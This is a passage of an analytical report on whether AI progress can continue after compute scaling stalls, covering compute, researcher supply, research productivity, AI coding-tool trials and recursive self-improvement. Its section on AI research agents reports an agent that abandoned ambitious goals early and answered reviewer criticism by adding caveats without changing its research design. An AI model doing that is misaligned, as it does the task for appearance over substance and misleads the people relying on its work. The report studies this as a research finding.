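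But among innovations that needed significant compute, the amount used grew about 2.5x a year, much faster than chips became cheaper. If that continues, a typical innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s. That would still be a small share of a large company's compute. OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, enough to run about 1,700 such projects at once.

Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments, earlier work that made an innovation possible, and later tests on larger models. They also cover only published pretraining methods. The amount of compute a leading company uses for research is therefore higher, perhaps by a lot. But researchers used the compute they had, and could probably have managed with less.

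Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, separated methods that help at any scale from those that mainly help large models. In tests on small networks, combining methods of the first kind cut the compute needed by up to a factor of 3.5. Methods meant for large models made the smallest networks worse, but caught up as the networks grew. Sanderson and colleagues estimate that the transformer cut compute by a factor of 20 to 50 at the scale used in its original paper, far more than the combined methods that help at any scale.

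These findings are compatible with those of Gundlach and colleagues, because discovering a method and benefiting from it can require very different amounts of compute. Researchers invented the transformer using eight chips, but most of its benefit came from training runs millions of times larger. Small experiments are also a poor guide to what works at large scale. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale and then fail at large scale. Researchers may also drop ideas that would have worked at large scale because they look useless in small tests.

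After scaling reaches a limit, companies would still have the chips for large tests. Researchers could keep inventing methods with little compute and trying the best ones at full size. But they would lose the extra gain that existing methods used to bring each time training runs grew.

### Whether more researchers can replace experiments

A company that can't get more chips could hire more people, or use AI systems, to design better experiments. How well this works depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labor and compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other. When it is above 1, companies can largely make up for scarce compute with more research labor. When it is below 1, additional labor soon achieves little without more compute, and at 0 it achieves nothing.

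Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how well compute and researchers substitute for each other, using the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that time compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries. If companies respond to such a change by using far more compute per researcher, the two are probably good substitutes.

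Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution between labor and compute of 2.58, which suggests that labor can replace compute quite easily. But this estimate treats all research compute as equally useful, even though full-scale experiments become more expensive as models grow. When they instead counted how many near-full-scale experiments a company could afford, the elasticity dropped to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0. The same data support almost opposite conclusions, depending on whether small experiments are informative enough.

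The data include only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to estimate many salaries from job postings and similar sources. They also had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. As they point out, this assumption fixes the number of full-scale experiments in advance and could make the lower estimate badly wrong. The higher estimate is also uncertain, since it fell to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently.

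Taken literally, the lower estimate is also hard to reconcile with the record. If the number of full-scale experiments had stayed constant for a decade and labor could not replace them, methods should have improved more and more slowly, as in the model with constant inputs. The record shows no clear sign of such a slowdown, although gains from larger training runs may have partly hidden one.

The formula with 0.33 and 0.67 assumes an elasticity of exactly 1, which lies between the two results. If the true value is well above 1, continued hiring could keep progress faster than the table shows, but if it is near 0, the rows with a growing staff overstate progress.

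Even in that case, a scaling limit would remove one reason companies need more chips. While models keep growing, a company needs more chips every year just to run the same number of full-scale experiments. Once models stop growing, it can run that number each year with the chips it already has, and more with better chips.

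## Whether the supply of researchers can keep progress up

AI companies could make up for some of the missing compute by hiring more researchers, as long as enough capable people exist and someone keeps paying them. The new researchers would also have to find ideas that existing researchers had missed, which usually gets harder as a field matures.

### How fast the workforce has grown

OpenAI's staff was growing about 1.6x a year in 2025, and its hiring has since sped up. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in March that the company planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to about 8,000 by the end of the year, nearly 1.8x. Anthropic started smaller and has grown about 3x a year, judging by staff counts Epoch AI compiles from company statements and press reports.

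Many of these people do no research. OpenAI's plan also covered sales, engineering and product development. Epoch AI reviewed job postings at the leading companies and found openings for robot hardware, social products and a jobs platform. The number of researchers may therefore be growing more slowly than total staff, but the public figures don't separate the two.

Conference submissions are a rough guide to the wider field's growth. Submissions to NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, rose from about 3,200 in 2017 to 10,400 in 2022 and 21,600 in 2025, or about 1.27x a year. The number of researchers has probably grown a little more slowly, because many now submit several papers and AI tools have made papers quicker to write.

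Companies have grown faster than the field partly by hiring people who would once have stayed at universities. According to Stanford's AI Index, 41% of new AI doctoral graduates in the United States and Canada took jobs in industry in 2011, and 71% did in 2022. This source of growth is nearly exhausted. If every graduate went to industry, companies would gain only about 40% more new doctorates, and universities would have no new graduates to hire as teachers for the next group.

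High pay also suggests that capable people are scarce. Zero G Talent, a recruiting site, lists an Anthropic software engineering job at $405,000 to $485,000 a year. Stock can be worth more than the salary. OpenAI's operating loss for the third quarter of 2026 was $2.6 billion larger with stock-based pay included. If the company had 6,000 to 8,000 employees, that comes to about $325,000 to $430,000 each for three months. High pay attracts newcomers slowly, and in the meantime much of it goes to moving people already in the field from one company to another.

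Migration affects where progress happens more than how much happens. The think tank MacroPolo traced the careers of leading researchers who published at NeurIPS. Between 2019 and 2022, the share working in the United States fell from 59% to 42%, while the share working in China rose from 11% to 28%. A researcher who stays in Beijing still adds to the world's stock of ideas, but may be able to test fewer of them because US export controls limit the chips available there.

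### How long hiring can continue

The leading companies can increase their research staff faster than the field grows only by employing a rising share of the field's researchers. Nobody has counted the world's capable AI researchers, so the starting shares below are guesses.

| Share of capable researchers the leading companies employ now | Their research staff grows | Time until they employ half |
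|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6x a year | 7 years |
| 10% | 1.8x a year | 5 years |
| 20% | 1.6x a year | 4 years |
| 20% | 1.8x a year | 3 years |

The calculation assumes that the field keeps growing 27% a year. Hiring at the present pace would then become very difficult between 2029 and 2033, which fits Todd's estimate of the early 2030s. The companies could keep hiring after that, but only about as fast as the field grew. That rate would still exceed the roughly 18% a year by which research staff would need to grow to match the pace of progress before 2010.

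Training a new specialist through a doctorate usually takes five or six years in North America, so most of the people who will graduate by 2031 have already started. Retraining people from other fields is quicker. Physicists, mathematicians and programmers have moved into AI in large numbers, including Dario Amodei, who trained as a biophysicist. If companies can keep drawing on neighboring fields, the dates in the table are too early.

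### What would happen if funding stopped growing

Whitfill and colleagues point out that the same investment pays for both staff and compute, so growth in the two would probably slow together. In their model, halving the growth of both halves the rate of progress. If compute growth halved but hiring continued at its old pace, they calculate that progress would slow by about 45% instead of 50%, so continued hiring would make up for only about a tenth of the loss.

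A company short of money would still have good reason to keep its researchers, because they cost much less than chips. For example, keeping 1,000 researchers at $2 million a year each would cost OpenAI $2 billion a year, or 2.5% of what it expects to spend in 2026. But much of their pay is stock, which would lose value just when the company needed it to persuade people to stay.

After the technology crash began in 2000, interest in majoring in computer science among students entering US universities fell by more than 60% by 2004. Yet the number of computing doctorates that North American universities awarded each year roughly doubled between 2002 and 2008, probably because there were fewer good jobs and more people who already had a computing degree stayed at university. After an AI crash, the number of researchers might likewise keep growing for several years and fall short only later, when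 the smaller undergraduate classes reached graduate school. While the number was growing, more researchers would be at universities, where they would have far less compute than at companies.

### Declining research productivity

Even a growing workforce may not be enough to hold the pace. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, divide progress into two parts:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

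They measure the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the typical wage of a skilled worker, so money for laboratory equipment counts too. Research productivity is the growth per effective researcher.

Their best-known case is Moore's law. From 1971 to 2014 the number of transistors on a chip grew at a continuous rate of about 35% a year, while the research effort behind that growth rose 18-fold. Research productivity, the growth produced per unit of effort, therefore fell to one-eighteenth of its starting level, halving about once a decade. Bloom and his co-authors found the same pattern in crop yields, medicine and individual companies. According to the blog Nintil, a later study that applied their method outside the United States also found a decline.

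Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* points out that part of the decline in research productivity comes from measuring progress in percentages, and questions whether constant exponential growth is the right benchmark. Doubling the transistors on a chip meant adding a few thousand in 1971 and billions by 2014. A researcher who adds a million times as many transistors as a predecessor hardly seems less productive. For AI, though, percentages are the relevant measure, because researchers would have to replace compute that has been multiplying every year.

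Moore's law is also an encouraging precedent. The chip industry kept up exponential progress for more than 40 years by increasing its research effort by only about 7% a year. Each percentage point of growth in effort supported about five points of progress. The estimate for OpenAI in the previous section (λ/β of 0.95) implies that one point of growth in effort supports only about one point of progress in AI methods.

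This difference matters a lot after a scaling limit. Suppose spending on compute stays flat, chips improve 1.4x a year, and research staff grows 1.27x a year, in line with the field. With weights of 0.67 for staff and 0.33 for experiments, total research effort grows about 1.31x a year.

| How quickly ideas get harder to find | Growth in effort needed for methods to improve 3x a year | Long-run gain from methods if effort grows 1.31x a year |
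|---|---|---|
| As in chip-making | 1.25x a year | 3.9x a year |
| As estimated for OpenAI | 3.2x a year | 1.3x a year |

If AI followed the chip industry's pattern, ordinary workforce growth would be enough to keep methods improving 3x a year. But that pattern probably overstates how much progress AI gets from research effort. OpenAI's research effort, weighted the same way, has grown about 2.2x a year. By the chip industry's ratio, this should have improved methods by nearly 50x a year, the very top of Ho's range. If Ho's best guess of 10x a year is right, each 1% increase in effort supports about a 3% improvement in methods, and the improvement after the scaling limit would settle at a little over 2x a year.

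All three ratios lead to the same relative slowdown. Research effort would double about a third as often as before, so in the long run methods would improve about a third as fast as they have recently. Progress would still stay well above zero for as long as the workforce kept growing.

### What concentration adds

The leading AI companies employ many of the best-known researchers, who can test their ideas on thousands of chips and work with colleagues who have already dealt with the usual failures of large training runs. Compute per person has also been rising. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that OpenAI's compute spending grows 3x a year, so at the planned rate of hiring, compute spending per employee rises about 1.7x a year.

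This advantage would shrink after a scaling limit. If compute grew 1.4x a year and research staff 1.27x, compute per researcher would rise by only about 10% a year. If staff kept growing 1.6x a year, compute per researcher would fall by about an eighth each year, leaving each researcher with fewer experiments.

Companies publish much less than they used to, so know-how now spreads largely when people change jobs. Keenable's *Frontier AI researcher moves since 2025* (2026) lists 33 publicly reported moves by 31 researchers among OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Thinking Machines Lab between January 2025 and late August 2026. The true number is higher, because the list leaves out unannounced moves. Job changes prevent some duplicated work, but they also mean that the same people, with similar training, choose the direction of research at several companies.

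### Large fields and new ideas

In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) argue that a field can grow so large that new ideas have trouble getting noticed. When thousands of papers appear every month, readers can't judge each one on its merits, so they rely on familiar work to make sense of new papers. Authors respond by tying their papers to that familiar work. New ideas also compete with one another for attention, so few get enough to spread through the field.

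To test this, Chu and Evans examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In larger fields, the most-cited papers took a bigger share of new citations and kept their places longer. The top 1% of papers in electrical engineering received 8.6% of citations when the field produced 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it produced 100,000. Chu and Evans also compared each field's 50 most-cited papers from one year to the next. The correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means no change in order, rose from 0.25 in fields with 1,000 papers a year to 0.74 in fields with 100,000.

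They also measured disruption. A paper scores high if later authors cite it without citing the older work it built on, which suggests that the paper replaced that work. The last row of the table shows the shares multiplied by the size of the field.

| Papers published in the field each year | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of papers that disrupt more than they develop earlier work | 49% | 27% | 13% |
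| Share that rank among the most disruptive 5% | 8.8% | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| Number that rank among the most disruptive 5% | 88 | 360 | 600 |

A larger field still produces more disruptive papers, but far fewer than its size would suggest. When a field grows from 10,000 papers to 100,000, the number of highly disruptive ones rises by only about two-thirds. This resembles the fall in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues found, although they measured technical results rather than citations.

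The study can't show that a field's size causes the slowdown, although the two were still linked after accounting for the passage of time. A field may grow because its researchers have found something worth building on. Chu and Evans take this explanation seriously in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* and can't rule it out. It fits deep learning well, since many people entered the field after AlexNet showed that the method worked.

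AI may also be partly exempt from the slowdown in large fields. A 2021 blog post, *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)*, calls the argument "very plausible" but makes an exception for tools that a small laboratory can check for itself, such as deep learning. If a new training method clearly beats the old one on a benchmark, researchers can adopt it even if its author isn't famous. The exception applies less to methods that work only in very large training runs, because only a few companies can check them.

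### Evidence that AI research has narrowed

In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) provide more direct evidence about AI up to 2020. They picked out the AI papers from 1.84 million on a site where researchers post work before peer review, used software to sort the words in the abstracts into more than 500 topics, and measured how widely each year's papers were spread over these topics.

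On most of the measures Klinger and his co-authors used, the diversity of topics in AI research rose strongly after 2012 and then stagnated from about 2017. The field was still expanding rapidly, with 60% of the AI papers in the collection appearing after 2018, so the extra researchers had not made it broader. The result held under different ways of sorting topics, selecting AI papers, and balancing the number of papers from each year. One measure, which ignores how many papers each topic attracts, showed a somewhat different trend.

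AI research involving companies was less diverse than other AI research on every measure used. The comparison drew repeated random samples of 1,000 papers from each group, all published after 2015. Research involving companies concentrated on deep learning, advertising, recommendation systems and the efficient use of graphics chips. It gave less attention to symbolic methods, which represent knowledge as explicit rules, and to evolutionary methods, which improve programs by repeated variation and selection.

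The difference is less clear between individual organizations. Among 188 of the most active, companies tended to do narrower research after adjusting for how much they published, but in most versions of the analysis the effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Some of the narrowest research came from Stanford, MIT, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon, as well as from Google and Microsoft. So companies hiring professors away does not fully explain the narrowing.

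Klinger and colleagues describe a reason to expect most researchers to work on the popular method, even if the field would do better with more variety. Keeping an unfashionable method alive benefits everyone if the popular one fails, but it hurts the careers of the researchers who do it.

Their data end before ChatGPT, so they can't show whether the narrowing has continued. A narrow focus can also help. The field concentrated on deep learning before it produced GPT-3 and GPT-4, and a more even spread of effort might have delayed them. But if scaling stopped producing gains, fewer people would know enough about the alternatives to develop them quickly.

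### Laboratories that pursue other approaches

Without waiting for scaling to fail, several prominent researchers have started companies to look for methods that need less data, learn from something other than text, or both. One of them is Sutskever, who calls the present an "age of research".

| Laboratory | Known funding | Aim | Public results when it raised its latest known funding |
|---|---|---|---|
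| Safe Superintelligence (Ilya Sutskever) | about $3 billion by April 2025 | a safe superintelligence, with new training methods | none |
| World Labs (Fei-Fei Li) | about $1.2 billion by February 2026 | models that understand and generate three-dimensional spaces | Marble, a product that creates 3D scenes |
| AMI Labs (Yann LeCun) | about $1 billion by March 2026 | models that learn how the physical world behaves, mainly from video and sensors | none from the company itself |
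| Ineffable Intelligence (David Silver) | about $1 billion by April 2026 | systems that learn by trial and error without relying on human text | none |
| Flapping Airplanes | $180 million by January 2026 | models that learn from much less data | none |

LeCun's approach already had a working example from his time at Meta. In 2025 his colleagues there released V-JEPA 2, which learned from more than a million hours of video to predict what happens next in a scene. It predicts a simplified description of the scene rather than every pixel. After further training on only 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan a robot arm's movements. The arm picked up unfamiliar objects and put them in the right place in roughly 65% to 80% of attempts. This is a real achievement with so little robot data, but it doesn't show that the method could replace language models at programming or mathematics.

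In November 2026, the two highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index still belonged to models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The index is a poor test of systems that learn from video or control robots, because its benchmarks mostly suit language models. But the scores suggest that no alternative had yet overtaken large language models at the work they do best.

These laboratories show that well-known researchers can raise money for other approaches, and that some will do so even while scaling still works. But together the five had raised only a little over $6 billion in the rounds listed here, about what Anthropic spends on compute in two months. Some researchers have also moved to large companies. Daniel Gross, a co-founder of Safe Superintelligence, left for Meta in 2025, and two co-founders of Thinking Machines Lab returned to OpenAI in early 2026. Zero G Talent reports that John Jumper,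 who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left DeepMind for Anthropic, and that Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, joined OpenAI. As long as the large companies offer the most compute and the highest pay, most leading researchers have little reason to leave.

If scaling reached a limit, more researchers would want to try something new, but investors might have less money for them. Laboratories that have already raised money could last a long time if they stayed small. Fifty people at $2 million a year each cost $100 million a year, so $1 billion would pay them for ten years, though large experiments would use it up much sooner. Even ten years may be too short for a new approach. Researchers working on convolutional networks waited more than 20 years for fast enough chips and enough data. A promising method found today could develop much faster, since the chips to test it already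 exist.

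## Whether tools and AI research assistants can keep progress up

Tools could make up for some of the missing compute by helping the same researchers test more ideas. Ordinary tools, such as programming libraries, save a fixed amount of work on each experiment for as long as someone maintains them. AI assistants can save a growing amount of work, but only while the models behind them keep improving.

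### What ordinary tools saved

PyTorch, the free software that Facebook released in 2017 for building and training networks, automated one of the most tedious parts of a researcher's job. To train a network, a program has to calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect the error. Researchers who invented a new kind of layer used to derive the formulas for this by hand, program them, and check them by nudging parameters one at a time. A mistake could take days to find, because the network might still learn, but badly. PyTorch records each calculation as the program runs and works backward through the record to calculate these effects, so the researcher only has to write the new layer and add one line of code.

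Other tools save different kinds of work. CUDA, which Nvidia released in 2007, let researchers program graphics chips without having to express their calculations as graphics operations. Shared libraries supply working copies of published models, and standard test suites save each laboratory from writing its own. Open models also save compute. According to Meta, training the smallest Llama 3.1 model took about 1.5 million GPU-hours, and a researcher who starts from that model doesn't have to repeat that training.

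Suppose an experiment takes ten days, six of them spent programming, and a new library cuts the programming to one day. The researcher can now run twice as many experiments a year, a lasting but one-time increase. In the model Whitfill and colleagues use, with their estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find, a one-time doubling of research effort speeds up progress for a while. Growth then returns to its old rate, with methods about 1.9 times as efficient as they would otherwise have been. If efficiency triples each year, that is a lead of about seven months.

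PyTorch and CUDA give today's researchers an advantage over those working before 2010, who had no PyTorch and barely any CUDA. But researchers in 2023 already had both, so these tools do little to help progress exceed the pace just before 2024.

### Controlled trials of AI coding assistants

In early 2025, METR tested whether AI made experienced programmers faster. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces a summary of the design, in which sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with an interval of 2% to 39%, though the developers believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster.

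The slowdown may have been specific to experts working on code they knew well. Exame's *IA aumentou em 26% as tarefas concluídas por desenvolvedores, diz estudo* (2026) describes three randomized trials, with 4,867 developers, of simpler assistants that only suggested code completions. Developers with access finished 26% more tasks, and the less experienced gained most.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) found that AI reduced the time per task by 18% among developers from the first trial and by 4% among new recruits, but neither result was statistically distinguishable from zero. By then many developers refused to work without AI, even for $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks that prohibited it. The trial therefore missed many tasks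 on which AI helped most, and METR thinks the true gain was probably larger.

A trial can avoid this problem by giving everyone an AI model and varying which one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a script that trains a language model. Each participant was randomly assigned either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x.

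This is good evidence that a better model can make a person much faster at some research work. But the pilot covered only one task, which had an obvious measure of success. It also compared two assistants with each other, so it doesn't show how either compares with using no AI.

### From more code to more finished software

Studies inside companies can track what happens to the extra code. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests. A pull request is a set of changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to review and add to the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The study compared each developer's output before and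 after they started using AI, and accounted for other trends by comparing them with colleagues whose AI use had not changed.

Output rose by only about 12% when a developer started using AI, and doubled after roughly nine months of use. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. The pull requests also became larger, so developers were not just splitting the same work into more pieces. But output hardly rose in the company's oldest code.

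Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests. Automated checks took over much of the work, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The company did not undo changes more often than before, which suggests that quality did not fall. But it paid for unlimited AI use and encouraged staff to experiment, so He and colleagues treat their result as closer to an upper limit than to an average.

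Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, examined more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active person from the same week a year earlier. The combined effect of code completion, interactive agents and agents that work alone was much larger for code than for finished software:

| What developers produced | After adopting all three kinds of tool |
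|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 3.9x |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.3x |

Demirer and colleagues found that more new apps appeared in most of the four app marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps did not rise in any of them. They attribute the shrinking gains to the human work needed at each later stage. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort is 0.25, so additional code is a poor substitute for the people who review, combine and release it. If code and human work had equal weight at some stage, even an unlimited supply of code would raise that stage's output by only 26%.

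*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found the same bottleneck in 300 million work events at 718 companies. Agents increased the amount of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%, but did not significantly change how many planned tasks companies completed (UA.News, *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*). The average time to review and merge a change rose from about 7 days to 10.5 (TechRadar, *AI agents are great at writing new code*).

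AI research may gain more from AI coding tools than ordinary software development does, because the code for an experiment often has to run only once and never reaches a customer. But researchers still have to choose the experiments, find chips to run them on and work out what the results mean. Software releases give a rough indication of how much those remaining steps can slow a field once code is easy to produce.

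### Whether agents can do the research itself

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested the other steps directly. They gave an agent running on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 the main questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 worth of AI use and additional chips. The researchers who wrote each paper then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

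The agent did all the engineering without help, but both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. It had proposed directions much like those the human researchers had taken, but dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. It gave up its most ambitious goals within the first ten hours. When AI reviewers criticized the work, it added caveats instead of changing the research design. It finished with more than half of its $3,000 unspent, so a larger budget would probably not have led to better papers.

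A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had similar results. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Better models have also come out since. Still, Kirgis and colleagues found weaknesses in judging which results matter and in abandoning an approach that isn't working, which is where researchers would most need help after a scaling limit.

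### The effect inside Anthropic

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its research is automated. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings.

Anthropic's overall pace has risen much less than the index. Its documentation for Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5x or more, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and its documentation for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7x. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave a higher figure, 1.9x on Anthropic's benchmark index, because it included models the company had not yet released. Infobae reports that the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3x to 3x,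 and that METR attributes about 80% of it to AI, with great uncertainty.

Taken at face value, these numbers mean that Anthropic would have sped up to about 1.2x without AI, and AI raised this to 1.9x, an increase of about 60%. Its staff report far larger effects. In informal polls, employees using the best internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double the figure from a few months before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

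There are good reasons to discount such estimates. Respondents to a separate METR (2026) survey of 349 technical workers thought AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier trial in which developers had misjudged their speed, gave lower estimates than any other group. METR (2026) also criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions. Even a real twelvefold gain for individuals could shrink greatly if they still had to wait for the same experiments.

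The speed-up is less visible from outside. Thezvi grants that someone looking only at released models could see one jump, with Claude Mythos, and no other change of pace. This may be why the Epoch Capabilities Index has stayed close to its trend.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agrees with many of METR's findings. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that METR does not think AI can yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and had little confidence in that conclusion. Anthropic's compute and staff were growing quickly throughout the period, so its experience doesn't show what AI assistance would achieve without that growth.

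### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out how much AI would have to help for progress to keep speeding up with no growth in staff or compute. The strength of the loop from better methods to better models and back, *f*, is the product of three terms:

*f* = return to research × gain in research effort per unit of capability × gain in capability from better methods

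Progress speeds up by itself if *f* is greater than 1. They use 1 for the return to research, because methods and research effort both seem to have grown about 3x a year. They use 6.5 for the last term, which means tenfold better methods raise the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 15 points. The middle term then has to be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional point on the index must make research at least 15% or so more productive.

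Nobody has good measurements of the middle term, the productivity gain per point, so Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic staff have reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% per point, well short of 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but also that the gain per point has been rising.

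The threshold is at least as uncertain as the estimate. If methods improve 10x a year, as Ho thinks most likely, and research effort grows only 3x, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to 7%. A fourfold gain in productivity would then be enough. If AI has only doubled productivity, the gain is about 4% per point, which is below both thresholds.

Even a loop that can't sustain itself makes progress faster than it would otherwise be. Each improvement in methods makes research a little more productive, which leads to a smaller further improvement, and so on. If *f* stays constant below 1 and the return to research is 1, growth settles at

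growth of methods = (growth of other research effort + *f* × growth of training compute) ÷ (1 − *f*)

The table applies this to a case where, after a scaling limit, compute grows 1.4x a year and research staff 1.27x. It uses the same weights for staff and experiments as before. These are rough calculations and do not come from the paper.

| How much 16 index points raise research productivity | *f* | Methods improve | Index rises |
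|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0 | 1.3x a year | 4 points a year |
| 2x | 0.28 | 1.7x a year | 5.5 points a year |
| 4x | 0.56 | 2.9x a year | 9 points a year |

The index has recently risen by 14 points a year, and by 6 for models without reasoning training. Doubling productivity would bring progress close to the older pace of 6 points, and quadrupling it would bring progress clearly above that, but neither would maintain the recent pace. These estimates may be slightly too high, since the same formula gives 16 points a year, compared with the observed 14, when compute grows 4x and methods improve 3x.

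The table also assumes that each further point on the index helps research as much as the last. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to speed up some parts of research far more than others, which could produce short bursts of progress. For instance, if a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, AI can at most double the program's speed.

### If models stopped improving

If models stopped improving, companies would keep the gain they already had from AI assistants, and could increase it for a while by using the same models more. About 95% of the companies in Chen and Stratton's sample had already introduced coding agents, so most of the increase would have to come from heavier use. There is plenty of room for that, since agents were responsible for only about 11% of these companies' pull requests. The developers that He and colleagues studied kept improving for months after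 they adopted AI, although some of that gain may have come from better models released in the meantime.

Running AI assistants also takes compute that researchers could use for experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. That share can grow another 100-fold only if it is still below 1%.

Giving up some experiments to run AI assistants can be worthwhile. If experiments have a weight of 0.33 in research effort, moving 20% of research compute from experiments to assistants reduces effort by about 7%, so the assistants have to make research about 8% more productive to break even. If they took half of the compute, they would have to make it about 26% more productive. Both break-even figures would be higher if human or AI labor were a worse substitute for experiments than this assumes.

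The conflict should ease over time, because better methods and chips make a model of fixed ability cheaper to run. If the compute needed fell by a factor of 3 each year, assistants that took 20% of a company's research compute would take about 7% a year later and 2% the year after that. The company could use the freed compute for experiments or to run more copies of the assistant. But these reductions depend on continued improvement in methods, at least in those for running existing models.

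Models might also stop improving while assistants continued to find better methods. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

capability = the smaller of (methods, training compute) × training compute

Under this assumption, once methods catch up with training compute, better methods add nothing until companies can train on more compute. The real relationship is probably less strict. Researchers may have found so many methods that need large training runs because they expected runs to keep growing. If runs stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work at the existing size.

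### The hardware lottery

Popular tools can also make it harder to leave a method that has stopped improving. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if another idea is better. Her main example is the long wait for neural networks to succeed. The computers of the 1980s and 1990s suited them poorly, and many people blamed the methods themselves.

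Chips and libraries now work best for neural networks, especially those that consist mostly of large matrix multiplications. A researcher with a very different idea may have to write slow custom code, which makes the idea look worse than it is. In 2019, Google researchers Paul Barham and Michael Isard described this problem with capsule networks, which Geoffrey Hinton had proposed as a better way to recognize objects. Capsule networks ran poorly on AI chips because the standard software had fast routines only for more conventional layers. Tools that are supposed to sustain progress after a scaling limit could therefore keep researchers working on transformers.

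One reply is that researchers can often adapt an idea to the hardware. Mamba, a 2023 alternative to the transformer by Albert Gu and Tri Dao, could not make full use of the parts of a graphics chip that multiply matrices. A year later they reformulated it to do so, and its central calculation ran two to eight times as fast. So the barrier is lower than it looks for ideas that researchers can express as matrix multiplication. The example also illustrates Hooker's point, since the chip's design influenced the form the idea took.

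AI assistants could lower the barrier further by writing fast custom code for unfamiliar methods. In METR's pilot, participants did related work, making a training script run faster, and the better model helped them a great deal. But assistants learn from existing code, most of which uses the popular tools, so they may be least helpful with the most unusual ideas. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, they also gave up on ambitious goals early, which is another reason to doubt that they would explore such ideas on their own. No assistant can make an existing chip efficient at a calculation its circuits were not built for. That takes a new chip, which is expensive to design, and few companies would pay for one before the idea had been shown to work.
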